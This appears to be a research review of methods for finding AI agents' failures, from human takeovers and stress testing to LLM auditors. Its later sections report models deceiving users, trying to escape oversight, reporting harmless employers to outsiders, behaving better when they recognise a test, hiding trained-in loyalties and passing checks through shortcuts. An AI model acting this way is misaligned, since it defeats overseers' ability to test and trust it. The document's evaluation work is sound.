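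The replacement action may not be very good either. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps, 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and scored actions by its estimates of their long-run value. The corrections scored lower than both the reference policy's actions and people's actions in ordinary demonstrations. The robot's final policy also preferred actions that differed from the human ones and had values at least as high. The researchers think the robot and the humans had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

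The rejection is usually more reliable than the replacement. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF* that people find it easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. In their example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. The takeover shows that something had gone wrong, but the agent should learn to avoid such situations, not to brake at the last moment. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies the simplest form of correction, an emergency stop, which shows that a person rejected the agent's behavior and when, but not what the agent should have done instead.

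### A run interrupted at the third step

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a pavement, one slab per step. Workers have poured fresh concrete just beyond the fifth slab, which the robot mistakes for dry pavement. The later the robot leaves the pavement, the more sharply it has to turn and the more likely it is to tip over. If it drives on from slab 1 instead of turning off there, it loses 0 points. The loss is 1 point at slab 2, 5 at slab 3, 20 at slab 4 and 50 at slab 5.

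The person watching accepts losses below 3 points. At slab 3 they reject "drive on" and steer the robot onto a cycle path beside the pavement, where it continues on its own.

| Step | Labels if nobody interrupts | What the corrected run shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slab 1, acceptable | Robot drives on, human does nothing |
| 2 | Slab 2, acceptable | Robot drives on, human does nothing |
| 3 | Slab 3, unacceptable | Human rejects driving on and turns onto the cycle path |
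| 4 | Slab 4, unacceptable | Robot drives along the cycle path, human does nothing |
| 5 | Slab 5, unacceptable | Robot drives along the cycle path, human does nothing |

The two runs share only their first three states. From step 4 the corrected run is on the cycle path, so it gives no information about slabs 4 and 5, where driving on would have done the most harm. Labels on the uninterrupted run would have marked all three dangerous slabs, but they would not have shown that the cycle path was a way out, and the robot would have ended up in the concrete. A searcher could also get labels for slabs 4 and 5 without driving there, for instance by showing the person a photograph of the robot at slab 4, but a person can correct an agent only in a state it has reached.

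The more cautious the overseer, the less the searcher learns about the worst states. A strict overseer, who rejects any loss, would take over at slab 2 and leave slabs 3 to 5 without a verdict. A lenient one, who accepts losses below 10, would take over at slab 4 and leave only slab 5 without a verdict. For the same reason, the lenient oracle's corrections gave the better map in Catcher.

### What silence means

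When a human watches a run, they do nothing on most steps. The simulated oracle that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used checked every action, so its silence was equivalent to explicit approval. A person may also stay silent because they looked away, failed to recognise the danger or expected the robot to recover.

The value of silence therefore depends on how often the person misses an unacceptable action. Suppose 5% of a robot's actions are unacceptable and the person never interrupts an acceptable one. If they miss one unacceptable action in five, a step they don't interrupt has about a 1% chance of being unacceptable. If they miss three in five, the chance is about 3%, more than half of the original 5%. Further runs do not help if the person misses the same thing every time. A supervisor who can't see the concrete from where they stand won't interrupt any run towards it.

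*MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, models how people decide whether to step in, so that the agent can learn from the steps where they chose not to. According to the paper, earlier algorithms either ignored those steps or weighted them by rules of thumb.

An unnecessary correction does more lasting damage to a map of blind spots than a missed one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat a single rejection as proof of a blind spot, which works only because their simulated oracle never rejects an acceptable action. With a nervous human, one unnecessary correction would mark a safe observation as a blind spot, and no number of later runs without a correction would remove the mark. An algorithm for human corrections would have to estimate the rate of false alarms, as their algorithm already did for demonstrations.

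### Where the verdicts run out

Ramakrishnan and colleagues found the same gap in Catcher as the missing verdicts at slabs 4 and 5. The oracle steered the agent away from bad fruit early, and an agent that started a game close to bad fruit did not move. With a lenient oracle, the agent asked for help less often when its map was based on corrections than when it was based on demonstrations, but it also earned less reward, which they attribute to this gap.

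The map may even be wrong there, not just blank. Some of the fruit on the dangerous side of the screen is good, and the oracle has no reason to interrupt an agent that moves under a good fruit. Because the agent cannot tell good fruit from bad, positions close to a fruit collect acceptable verdicts from good fruit and no rejections from bad fruit. Similarly, if the delivery robot has crossed slabs 4 and 5 many times when the pavement was dry, its record for those slabs contains no corrections.

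Those uneventful runs also make the 2020 repair possible. The repair extends each rejection to the observations that would probably have come next, using a transition model that estimates which observation tends to follow each observation and action. The delivery robot has driven from slab 3 to slab 4 and then slab 5 on dry days, so the model can predict that path. The rejection at slab 3 then also marks slabs 4 and 5, so the robot will ask for help if someone sets it down at slab 4, although it has never been to either slab on a day with fresh concrete.

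Passing the rejection too far ahead causes false alarms. Passing it five steps ahead would mark slabs 4 to 8, but slabs 7 and 8 are safe because they are beyond the concrete. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the mark could weaken with distance instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps.

The repair helped in FlappyBird as well as in Catcher. With ordinary corrections, the FlappyBird agent fell well short of one that always asked for help, but it came closer to the best possible reward when rejections were passed on.

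Both games have few features and simple movements, so the next observation is easy to predict. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that a transition model may be hard to estimate when observations have many dimensions, and suggest first compressing them into fewer features. The repair also assumes that a dangerous state and the safe state that looks the same lead to the same next observation. If the hidden feature changes what happens next, as ice changes how a robot moves, the model will predict the wrong next observation.

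They also added corrections to demonstrations, which show even fewer dangerous states. They started with 250 demonstration labels in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird, then added increasing amounts of correction data, with the rejections passed on. In both games, the agent earned more reward than it did with demonstrations alone. A searcher who already has recorded demonstrations could therefore get a better map by also watching the agent for a short session and correcting it.

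### Passing on the replacement as well

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, apply a similar idea to training an agent. Their program predicts where a simulated car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it repeats its current action, and shows the human the predicted path. When the human takes over, the program assumes they would also prefer their action to the agent's in the next few predicted states. It then trains the agent on these preferences.

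With a program standing in for the human, the trained car reached its destination in 81% of test runs. When the researchers trained it only on what the expert did during takeovers, without passing any preferences ahead, it succeeded in 42%. This comparison measures driving performance rather than the number of blind spots found, but it supports the view that a correction contains information about states the agent did not reach.

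The best distance was four steps. With fewer, the agent missed useful information about the states ahead, and with many more, its success rate declined. Long distances are a problem because the human's replacement action may not work in later states. At slab 3, a gentle turn takes the delivery robot clear of the concrete, but at slab 5 the same turn may come too late. The human's rejection of driving on still applies at slab 5. A search for blind spots needs only the rejection, so it may be able to look further ahead than a method that copies the human's action.

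A simpler predictor, which moves the agent's own car forward and assumes that all other traffic stands still, did almost as well, with 78% success. It would probably be less useful when an ambulance is coming up from behind, because it would treat the ambulance as stationary.

### Three readings of one takeover

Other researchers have tried to learn from corrections without treating them as labels. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, start from the idea that a person who doesn't take over has accepted the agent's action as good enough, even if they would have chosen another. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, estimates a cost Q for each action in each state and requires that

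- Q ≤ B for steps well before a takeover,
- Q > B for steps just before it, and
- the human's action at each step of the takeover has a lower Q than any other action there.

B is a fixed threshold, and the operator sets the share of steps that count as "just before". The first two conditions use the timing of the takeover, and only the third uses the replacement. An older method, HG-DAgger, copies the human's actions during takeovers and ignores the rest. Spencer and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way learns to recover from trouble but not to avoid it.

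RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives the agent's last action before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action 0, then trains the agent to maximise its reward. It therefore doesn't rely on the replacement being good. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions that made the takeover likely. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an action that leads to a penalised action one step later has a value of −0.9 until the agent learns to avoid the penalised action.

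The three approaches lead to different interpretations of the same takeover of the robot on the pavement. The table's entry for Expert Intervention Learning is based on the assumption that the operator considers the last half of the robot's steps before the takeover bad.

| Step | Blind spot map | Expert Intervention Learning | RLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Good enough | 0 |
| 2 | Acceptable | Bad | −1 |
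| 3 | Driving on is unacceptable | Copy the human's turn | 0 |

The methods disagree about step 2 because their overseers observe different things. The simulated oracle of Ramakrishnan and colleagues receives the agent's next action and rejects it in advance. A person usually sees only what the robot has already done, so the other two methods assign the error to the steps before the takeover. If this overseer did reject the plan to drive on from slab 3, those two methods wrongly assign the error to slab 2. If a slower person objected to driving on from slab 3 but took over at slab 4, the two methods assign the error to the right slab, and the blind spot map records slab 3 as acceptable.

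Cai and colleagues' simulator runs at ten steps per second, so someone who reacts half a second late takes control five steps after the action they objected to. RLIF then penalises a later action instead, and the blind spot map records several unacceptable actions as approved. Expert Intervention Learning allows for delay by marking a whole stretch of steps as bad, but the operator has to guess how long that stretch should be, and it will include some harmless steps.

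Teegavarapu and colleagues instead reward the agent when a human takes over. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the human's actions so that the agent explores where the human led it. If this bonus flowed back to earlier steps, as RLIF's penalty does, the agent would learn that getting into trouble leads to a reward, because it brings a takeover. They therefore keep a second estimate of long-run value without the bonus and use it to judge what follows each action.

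### When people actually step in

Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to take over when the agent's action is bad. Their main simulated overseer usually intervenes when the agent's action is worse than the expert's by more than a set margin. On simulated control tasks, their method, RLIF, did two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, which asks an expert what to do in the states the agent reaches.

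The people in the *Q-OIL* study did not behave like that overseer. Relative to the best available action, the agent's actions were about as good just before a takeover as when people did not take over. People took over after a stretch in which the expected long-run reward had stopped rising or had fallen. So the timing of a takeover showed that the last several steps had gone badly, but it did not single out one action. The researchers built a simulated overseer that takes over when progress over a fixed number of steps falls below a threshold.

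They then had four other people supervise a simulated robot on two tasks while it learned by each of six methods, for 48 runs. RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time, and Q-OIL did best. The new simulated overseer ranked the methods in the same order as the human trials did, while the older kinds matched the human ranking less closely. With only four people and six methods, this is limited evidence for the new overseer, but it is a good reason to distrust results from the older ones, including the 2020 blind spot results, which relied on an oracle that judged one action at a time.

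Cai and colleagues also compared Expert Intervention Learning with their own method, using a human in a driving simulator. After 10,000 steps, the Expert Intervention Learning agent reached the destination in 1% of test runs, although the human had controlled the car for 69% of the training. With their own method, the agent reached it in 76% of runs, and the human had controlled the car for 29% of the training. Spencer and colleagues had reported that their car, trained with Expert Intervention Learning, learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. The two tasks were different, and Cai and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so the gap may be due more to the settings than to the idea of learning from moments when the human does not intervene.

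If people step in when progress stalls, their corrections will be least informative about some of the worst blind spots. Anyone can see that a robot stuck against a wall has a problem, but a robot driving quickly towards fresh concrete seems to be doing well until it gets there, so only someone who has noticed the concrete will stop it. This is an inference from how people behaved with robot arms, where nobody had hidden a danger from the agent.

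*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) measured mistimed takeovers directly. Operators watched a robot in four scenarios, each with a preset failure point. Novices took over significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who waited until the robot was closer to the failure. The novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stalling, coming close to an obstacle or going back over the same ground. Like the strict overseer in the pavement example, a novice leaves more of the danger zone without verdicts. An experienced operator shows the searcher more, but has less time to prevent an accident.

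People can also correct a robot late, and in the data for *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), many corrections came near the end of the robot's movement. The study found that the timing of a correction helped predict the person's goal before they had finished correcting, but added little to what the finished correction showed about the task. Late corrections gave the least opportunity to use timing because the movement was almost over. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) avoids learning from takeovers because such methods work well only if the expert intervenes consistently.

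All these figures concern takeovers that happened. When an overseer misses a failure, the log looks the same as it does for an acceptable action. To measure the miss rate, the searcher has to plant failures and count how many the overseer stops. If an overseer stops 40 of 50 planted failures, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33%. The planted failures also have to resemble real ones, because an overseer who catches every stalled robot may still miss one that is moving too fast.

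### The budget becomes watching time

A search that collects labels is limited by the number of questions it can ask, while one that collects corrections is limited by the time someone can spend watching, including when nothing happens. Studies of interventions often report only part of this time. The minute of expert control that Spencer and colleagues report excludes the time the expert spent watching the car drive itself. Cai and colleagues count 2,900 steps of human data, but the person had to watch all 10,000. They describe this constant attention as a heavy mental burden, and display the car's predicted path partly to reduce it.

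Suppose the delivery robot does something unacceptable about once an hour. A person who watches it for 20 hours would make about 20 corrections. In the same time, a person could label 7,200 recorded cases at ten seconds each, all of them cases that a search had chosen. Corrections are still worth having if a person has to supervise the robot anyway, because they then take almost no extra work.

In this arrangement, a bandit algorithm chooses little beyond where a run starts and which runs someone watches. With three routes and one-hour runs, 20 hours allow 20 choices, or about seven per route. The bandit's uncertainty bonus is still about 0.9 for each route at that point, so it would spread its runs almost evenly, as in the short search through 35 photographs. A person with no algorithm might do much the same.

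The searcher can still fill the gap that corrections leave by choosing where runs start. After the takeover at slab 3, the searcher can start the next run at slab 4, in a simulator or on a closed pavement with a harmless patch in place of the concrete, so that the overseer has to judge the robot's action there. It would also help to ask the overseer after each takeover which action they objected to. The searcher would then get a label while the overseer still remembers the run, instead of having to guess the overseer's reaction time.

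When a user takes over from a software agent, the search for blind spots in that run may end. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often users hand control back to an agent after stepping in. If users finish the task themselves, the rest of the run records only their actions and can't be used to judge the agent.

The choice of which runs to watch matters most when one person supervises many agents. Someone who oversees fifty robots but can watch only one at a time sees 2% of the driving. The log has to record which runs they watched, because an algorithm that treats the absence of a correction as approval would otherwise count every action in the other 98% as acceptable.

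## What has happened when such searches were run on agents?

A literature search found no published run of the 2017 partition-and-bandit search on an agent's policy. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) may come closest. It is about finding high-impact failures on a limited budget, and it cites work on Thompson sampling and on tests for language-model agents.

Related work is harder to find because the vocabulary differs. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) uses "unknown unknowns" for states that an agent did not know existed. It shows how the agent can extend its value estimates to them, but does not search for the agent's errors. Engineers who do search for errors usually call the work safety validation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides it into finding any failure, finding the most likely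 failure, and estimating the probability of failure. "Black box" means that the tester can run the system and observe its behavior but does not use its internals. Lakkaraju and colleagues treated their classifiers the same way.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A search has almost no failures to learn from when an agent fails once in 100,000 runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem in a simulated human body that had learned to stand. A run counted as a failure if the head dropped below a set height. After about 300,000 training runs, the agent fell roughly once in 110,000 runs. A tester who started it from random postures would need more than 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more runs than the training took.

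Their search relies on earlier versions of the agent, which fell far more often. A neural network learns from the training records to predict how likely a fall is, given the starting posture and the stage of training. If the network needs 50 falls to learn which postures are dangerous, collecting them from the finished agent would take 5.5 million runs. A half-trained version that falls once in 1,000 runs would produce them in 50,000 runs, which have already taken place.

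A network trained on weak agents will overestimate how often the finished agent falls, but this does no harm if it ranks the postures correctly. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised case:

chance of failure = (difficulty of the start) × (weakness of the agent).

If a half-trained agent falls from 20% of crouching starts and 1% of upright ones, and the finished agent falls from 0.02% and 0.001%, a fall is twenty times as likely from a crouching start as from an upright one for both agents. The search draws many starting postures at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeats this until the agent falls.

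They ran the same search on a simulated racing car, where the searcher chose the shape of the track and any collision with a wall was a failure. The table gives the expected number of runs until the first failure for the median of five agents.

| Search | Standing body | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Starts that caused failures in training | 10,000 | no better than random |
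| Starts ranked by the network | 33 | 5 |

For the standing body, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. The simpler method of repeating the starts that had caused failures in training found no failures for one of the five standing agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starts but still fell from others.

The same network can help estimate how often the agent fails. The tester runs risky starts more often than they would come up naturally, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. A failure from a start run at ten times its natural rate counts a tenth as much. With this method, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 for the standing body, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. These results also show that the network did not overlook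 a large share of the failures, because the estimates would have been erratic if it had.

The method misses failures that the weaker versions did not share. The repaired delivery robot, which waits after two detours, sometimes blocks a hospital entrance. Its earlier versions never waited, so a search guided by their records would test low batteries and never the entrance. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest two safeguards. The standing body's network raises its failure estimate for postures unlike any in its training data, and a tester can add ordinary random runs to the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

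This method could work well on blind spots caused by a missing feature. If the simulator contains ambulances but the agent cannot recognise them, more training will not remove the error, so weak and strong versions of the agent share it. The network receives the starting conditions rather than the agent's observations, so it could learn that ambulances are dangerous. This is untested, because Uesato and colleagues did not hide any features from their agents.

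### Testing a strong agent without its training record

An outside tester rarely has records of an agent's earlier versions. Many testing methods look for low rewards instead, assuming that a run with a poor reward came close to failing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that this signal disappears once an agent performs well. In Cart Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, every successful run earns the same reward.

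Their method uses the definition of the task. For example, a pole is harder to balance if the cart starts at high speed, and a frozen lake is harder to cross if it has more holes. The tester specifies the hardest value of each setting, and the method spreads its tests evenly over the possible settings while giving priority to the hard values. If a setting runs from 0 to 1 and the tests so far used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the value farthest from all of them is 1, at a distance of 0.3, followed by 0.5, at a distance of 0.2. The method also adds some randomness to each choice.

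This more than halved the testing effort compared with random testing. The improvement is much smaller than the 3,000-fold gain for the standing body, but the agents were different and this method needs nothing from their training.

In the same study, Lin and colleagues plotted the failures of several agents and found that some clustered in solid blocks while others were isolated points. A search like the 2017 bandit's suits blocks, while evenly spread tests are better at finding isolated points, but the tester doesn't know in advance which pattern an agent has. Difficulty doesn't reliably predict failure either, since an agent can succeed at a hard version of a task and fail at an easier one.

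### Searching for a whole path to failure

In both of these methods, the tester chooses only how a run begins, while adaptive stress testing also controls what happens during the run. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) treats the search for a failing run as a separate reinforcement-learning problem. A second agent, the searcher, chooses the environment's behaviour at every step, and the tested system responds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a simulator that returns, at each step, the likelihood of the searcher's chosen events and whether a failure has occurred. The searcher's reward is highest when it causes a failure through the most likely events.

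Suppose the delivery robot with the battery problem has a route of three streets, each blocked 20% of the time, and takes a detour at every blockage. In one round in 10,000, a battery fault stops the robot even on a clear route. The searcher decides which streets are blocked and whether the fault occurs. At each step it receives the logarithm of the probability of what it chose, so its total is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence.

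| Sequence of events | Probability | Searcher's total | Robot stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blockages, no fault | 0.51 | −0.7 | No |
| Three blockages, no fault | 0.008 | −4.8 | Yes |
| No blockages, battery fault | 0.00005 | −9.9 | Yes |

The searcher also receives a penalty when a run ends without a failure, so it learns to block all three streets. Nobody has to judge any single detour, because the simulator plays the run to its end.

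Lee used the method to test a prototype collision-warning system for aircraft, looking for the most likely ways that two aircraft could come dangerously close. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, so a tester can use it to check whether a repair has created new errors. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and reported that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than Monte Carlo tree search, an established planning method, and did so more efficiently.

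The method tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019). Bansal and Weld would have recognised this weakness. The delivery robot's searcher would keep blocking three streets and never report the battery fault. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the same problem in methods that look for single failing runs in general.

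Corso and colleagues also found that the searcher tends to produce accidents the tested car could not have avoided, such as when a pedestrian steps out at the last moment. Such an accident need not involve a blind spot, because if every available action ends in a crash, the car's action is no worse than the best one and counts as acceptable. When Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the searcher's reward, it found a larger and more varied set of failures. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021) instead narrows the definition of failure. Its searcher controls the other vehicles and earns a reward only for accidents the tested car is responsible for.

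### Bandits and statistical models that choose scenarios

One tool for testing driving software uses a bandit. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) compares three ways of choosing the settings of simulated traffic scenarios. Halton sampling spreads the tests evenly regardless of their results, while cross-entropy sampling shifts them towards settings that have already produced failures. The bandit balances these two aims.

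Cross-entropy sampling, a simpler rule than the bandit, found the most failures. The bandit found slightly fewer, and Halton sampling found the fewest. But the bandit's failures were more varied than those of cross-entropy sampling. This is the best evidence so far that a bandit is useful for finding an agent's errors, though its advantage here was variety, while the 2017 experiments measured the number of errors found. The tool can also create any number of new scenarios of one kind, because it doesn't draw from a fixed pool as the 2017 search did.

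Bayesian optimization follows the same logic for settings that vary continuously. After each simulation, it fits a fast statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates a setting where a failure looks likely or the prediction is very uncertain. Suppose a car stops 8 metres short of a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, and 1 metre short of one who steps out 12 metres ahead. The model would predict a collision at about 11 metres, and the next test would go there. This works because the remaining distance to the pedestrian is a graded result. Uesato and colleagues rejected cross-entropy methods for their problem because they had only a yes or no for each run.

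*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) builds a testing framework for driving software on this idea. It warns that poorly constrained search methods can produce physically implausible or irrelevant failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a related approach to estimate how failures are distributed over the possible inputs. A tester can also use this estimate to find individual failures, including the most likely one.

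A more recent approach, *SPHINX* (2026), studies why a policy fails before designing further tests. It argues that varied scenarios do not necessarily help improve a particular driving policy, because many different behaviours can lead to the same crash or reward. The method therefore designs scenarios that target the causes of the tested policy's failures. *SPHINX* also notes that missing visual information alone often does not explain these failures, so a search through driving scenarios will turn up many errors that are not blind spots of the ambulance kind.

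### Robot arms

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, trained a searcher to find conditions under which a robot arm fails at a task such as lifting or stacking objects. In the simplest version, the searcher changes the scene one step at a time until the robot fails. It might turn the table black, then dim the lights to 50%, then change the table's size.

Physical runs are slow and can cause damage, so the main version makes most of its moves without running the robot. The researchers first record a limited number of runs under different conditions and label each as a success or a failure. A neural network then maps the runs into an abstract space where those with the same outcome are close together. The searcher moves through this space and earns a reward when the nearest recorded run is a failure. The reward is smaller if the searcher is far from any recorded run or keeps choosing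 the same point, which discourages it from finding the same failure repeatedly. The searcher then ranks the conditions by how likely the robot is to fail under them.

The researchers tested the rankings on 500 pairs of conditions, each with one where the robot had failed and one where it had succeeded. On three simulated tasks, the searcher ranked the failing condition higher in 81% of pairs on average, compared with 54% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o was given five worked examples. On 21 variations that were not in its training data, the searcher's accuracy was 61% to 80%, depending on the task. On a physical arm, it ranked four objects in the right order, including one that was new to it, but four objects are too few to prove much.

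Further training on the conditions the searcher ranked as most dangerous raised one lifting policy's accuracy from 68% to 93%. Training on all the known failures instead raised it to 85% and used about seven times as much data.

Lighting and colour are visible to the robot's camera, so more training can fix these errors, as it could for the classifier that mislabelled white dogs. The researchers also chose the recorded conditions based on where they already knew such robots fail. The searcher can combine and extend those conditions, but it cannot discover that a wet table matters if no recorded run includes anything similar.

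### Auditing agents built on language models

For agents built on language models, another language model now often runs the search. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short description of a situation to explore, such as a company assistant finding evidence of wrongdoing. An auditor model then invents the company, its files and its tools, plays the users, and talks with the model under test. It can pursue a promising line or go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the finished conversation on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.

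The first public trial used 111 instructions and 14 target models. Five models served as both auditors and judges, so each target model had 555 conversations and received 2,775 scores. The target models showed deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the instructions invite a given behaviour. They are better suited to comparing models.

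The auditor is a language model that chooses whatever looks promising, without a rule like the bandit's. Anthropic reports that current models are not very good at inventing broad strategies from scratch, so the tool works best with specific instructions from people. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) kept the instruction the same, varied the other context the auditor received, such as access to a real codebase or to results from a related benchmark, and found that this context can affect what an automated auditor brings out.

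*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) extended the earlier ProbeLLM search from single answers to agents that use files and tools. The system writes new versions of 14 benchmark tasks, each with a program that checks the result, and runs the agent on them. When the agent fails, a language model proposes a cause, such as stopping before saving the report, and the system writes "sibling" tasks where the same cause could lead to failure in a different setting. Between these follow-ups, it explores the category of task that has had the fewest tests so far. This spreads the search evenly but, unlike a bandit, ignores where the failures were.

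Across 22 combinations of a model and its surrounding software, the system collected 1,244 failures and sorted them into 536 described kinds. The sibling tasks in effect test whether errors cluster. Of 94 proposed causes that the system tried on at least three siblings, 48 never reproduced the error, and 20 reproduced it in at least two-thirds of the siblings. If these figures are typical, a search that assumes each error has others like it nearby would often be wrong. However, the language model may have proposed the wrong cause in some of the 48 cases, so the siblings would have tested for something else.

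The checking programs were often faulty. Of 1,451 attempts to build a test, Huang and colleagues rejected 349 because the reference solution failed or an agent that did nothing passed, and a reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common fault, in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. An agent that takes such a shortcut counts as a success, so the search never reports it. In 255 attempts, the checking program required something that the instructions had not mentioned, which would produce failures that were not the agent's fault.

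### Paying people to make agents fail

The largest crowd search on agents is probably a public competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The agents ran on 22 language models in 44 simulated settings, with tools that had no effect outside the test. Participants produced every targeted violation in every model.

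The organisers solved the problems that *Beat the Machine* ran into in 2011. Each setting had written criteria for success. An automated judge answered quickly, so participants could adjust and try again, and they could appeal to human experts. The prize pool was $171,800, or about $2.80 per success, compared with at most 50 cents for a confident error in 2011. There were prizes for speed, for the total number of successes, which rewards even repeats of one mistake, and for being the first to succeed, which rewards trying something new.

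About one attempt in 29 succeeded, but this rate doesn't show how often the agents fail in ordinary work, because the participants were trying to make them fail and many of them tried hundreds of times. To learn how an agent treats honest users, someone would have to pay participants to find a different kind of failure, such as a harmless request that the agent handles badly. Such failures are harder to judge because it is less clear what counts as a good result than what counts as a forbidden action.

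### Failures that no test looks for

| Search | What the searcher controls | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Starting posture or track | A fall, or a collision with a wall |
| Lee | The environment's behaviour at every step | Aircraft that come too close |
| Sagar and colleagues | Lighting, colours and objects | The robot did not complete its task |
| Huang and colleagues | Task, files and tools | A program rejects the result |
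| Anthropic | The whole simulated situation | High scores from a judge model |
| Competition of 2025 | Messages and data that reach the agent | A criterion written for each setting |

All these searches control the agent's circumstances, from its starting state to everything it meets during a run, and almost all of them work in simulation. This solves the problem that a searcher cannot pick an agent's state from a pool. It also removes people from most of the search. In the 2017 method, a person judges each case after the search finds it, whereas here people define failure beforehand and a program or model applies that definition to thousands of runs.

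The search cannot report an error that its definition of failure leaves out. If a test counts only collisions, a driving agent that fails to pull over for an ambulance may never hit it and so pass every run, however many ambulances the searcher adds to the traffic. A person watching one run would notice the error at once. Similarly, a robot arm that knocks over a glass while placing a cup on the shelf passes if the test checks only where the cup ends up.

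Petri partly avoids this problem, because two of its scales, "misaligned behavior" and "needs attention", cover anything the judge model rates as worrying. Anthropic admits that reasonable people will disagree about what belongs there. A broad scale can also catch behaviour that is wrong only in some circumstances. In follow-up tests with Petri, some models tried to report their simulated employer to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. But the judge is also a language model, and it would not flag an error that it shares with the tested model. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family.

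### Failures that the simulator cannot show

A search in simulation can also report failures that would never happen in the real world, or miss failures that would. Engineers can weed out the false ones by repeating the dangerous cases on a test track, as the 2025 study of Bayesian optimization describes. This doesn't work for failures that the simulator leaves out, because the search never reports them.

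The estimated failure rates have the same limit. Uesato and colleagues estimated that the standing body falls about once in 110,000 runs. That estimate applies to starting postures drawn from the simulator's distribution, on the simulator's floor. More runs would make it more precise, but no more accurate for a robot on wet pavement.

A language model may also recognise the simulation and behave better than it would in use, which would make the search underestimate its failures. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers rewrote the instructions to be more believable, and a second model made the auditor revise anything implausible. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Anthropic had no evidence about models that suspect a test without saying so.

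Making the situations more realistic also made the opportunities for misconduct come later and among more ordinary material, and some models overlooked them. The rate of drastic unrequested actions fell for several models, but a tester can't easily tell whether such a model would behave well or just failed to notice the opportunity. The third version of Petri, which Anthropic has handed to the non-profit Meridian Labs, can run the tested model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests went further by leaving the real internet open.

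Researchers can plant failures to measure what a search misses, as they can with a human overseer. Anthropic built AuditBench for this purpose. It is a set of 56 language models, each trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty, that it denies when asked. Giving an auditing agent different tools and comparing the results shows which tools help it find such behaviours. But somebody has already thought of every planted behaviour, so an auditor that succeeds on all 56 models might still miss a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.
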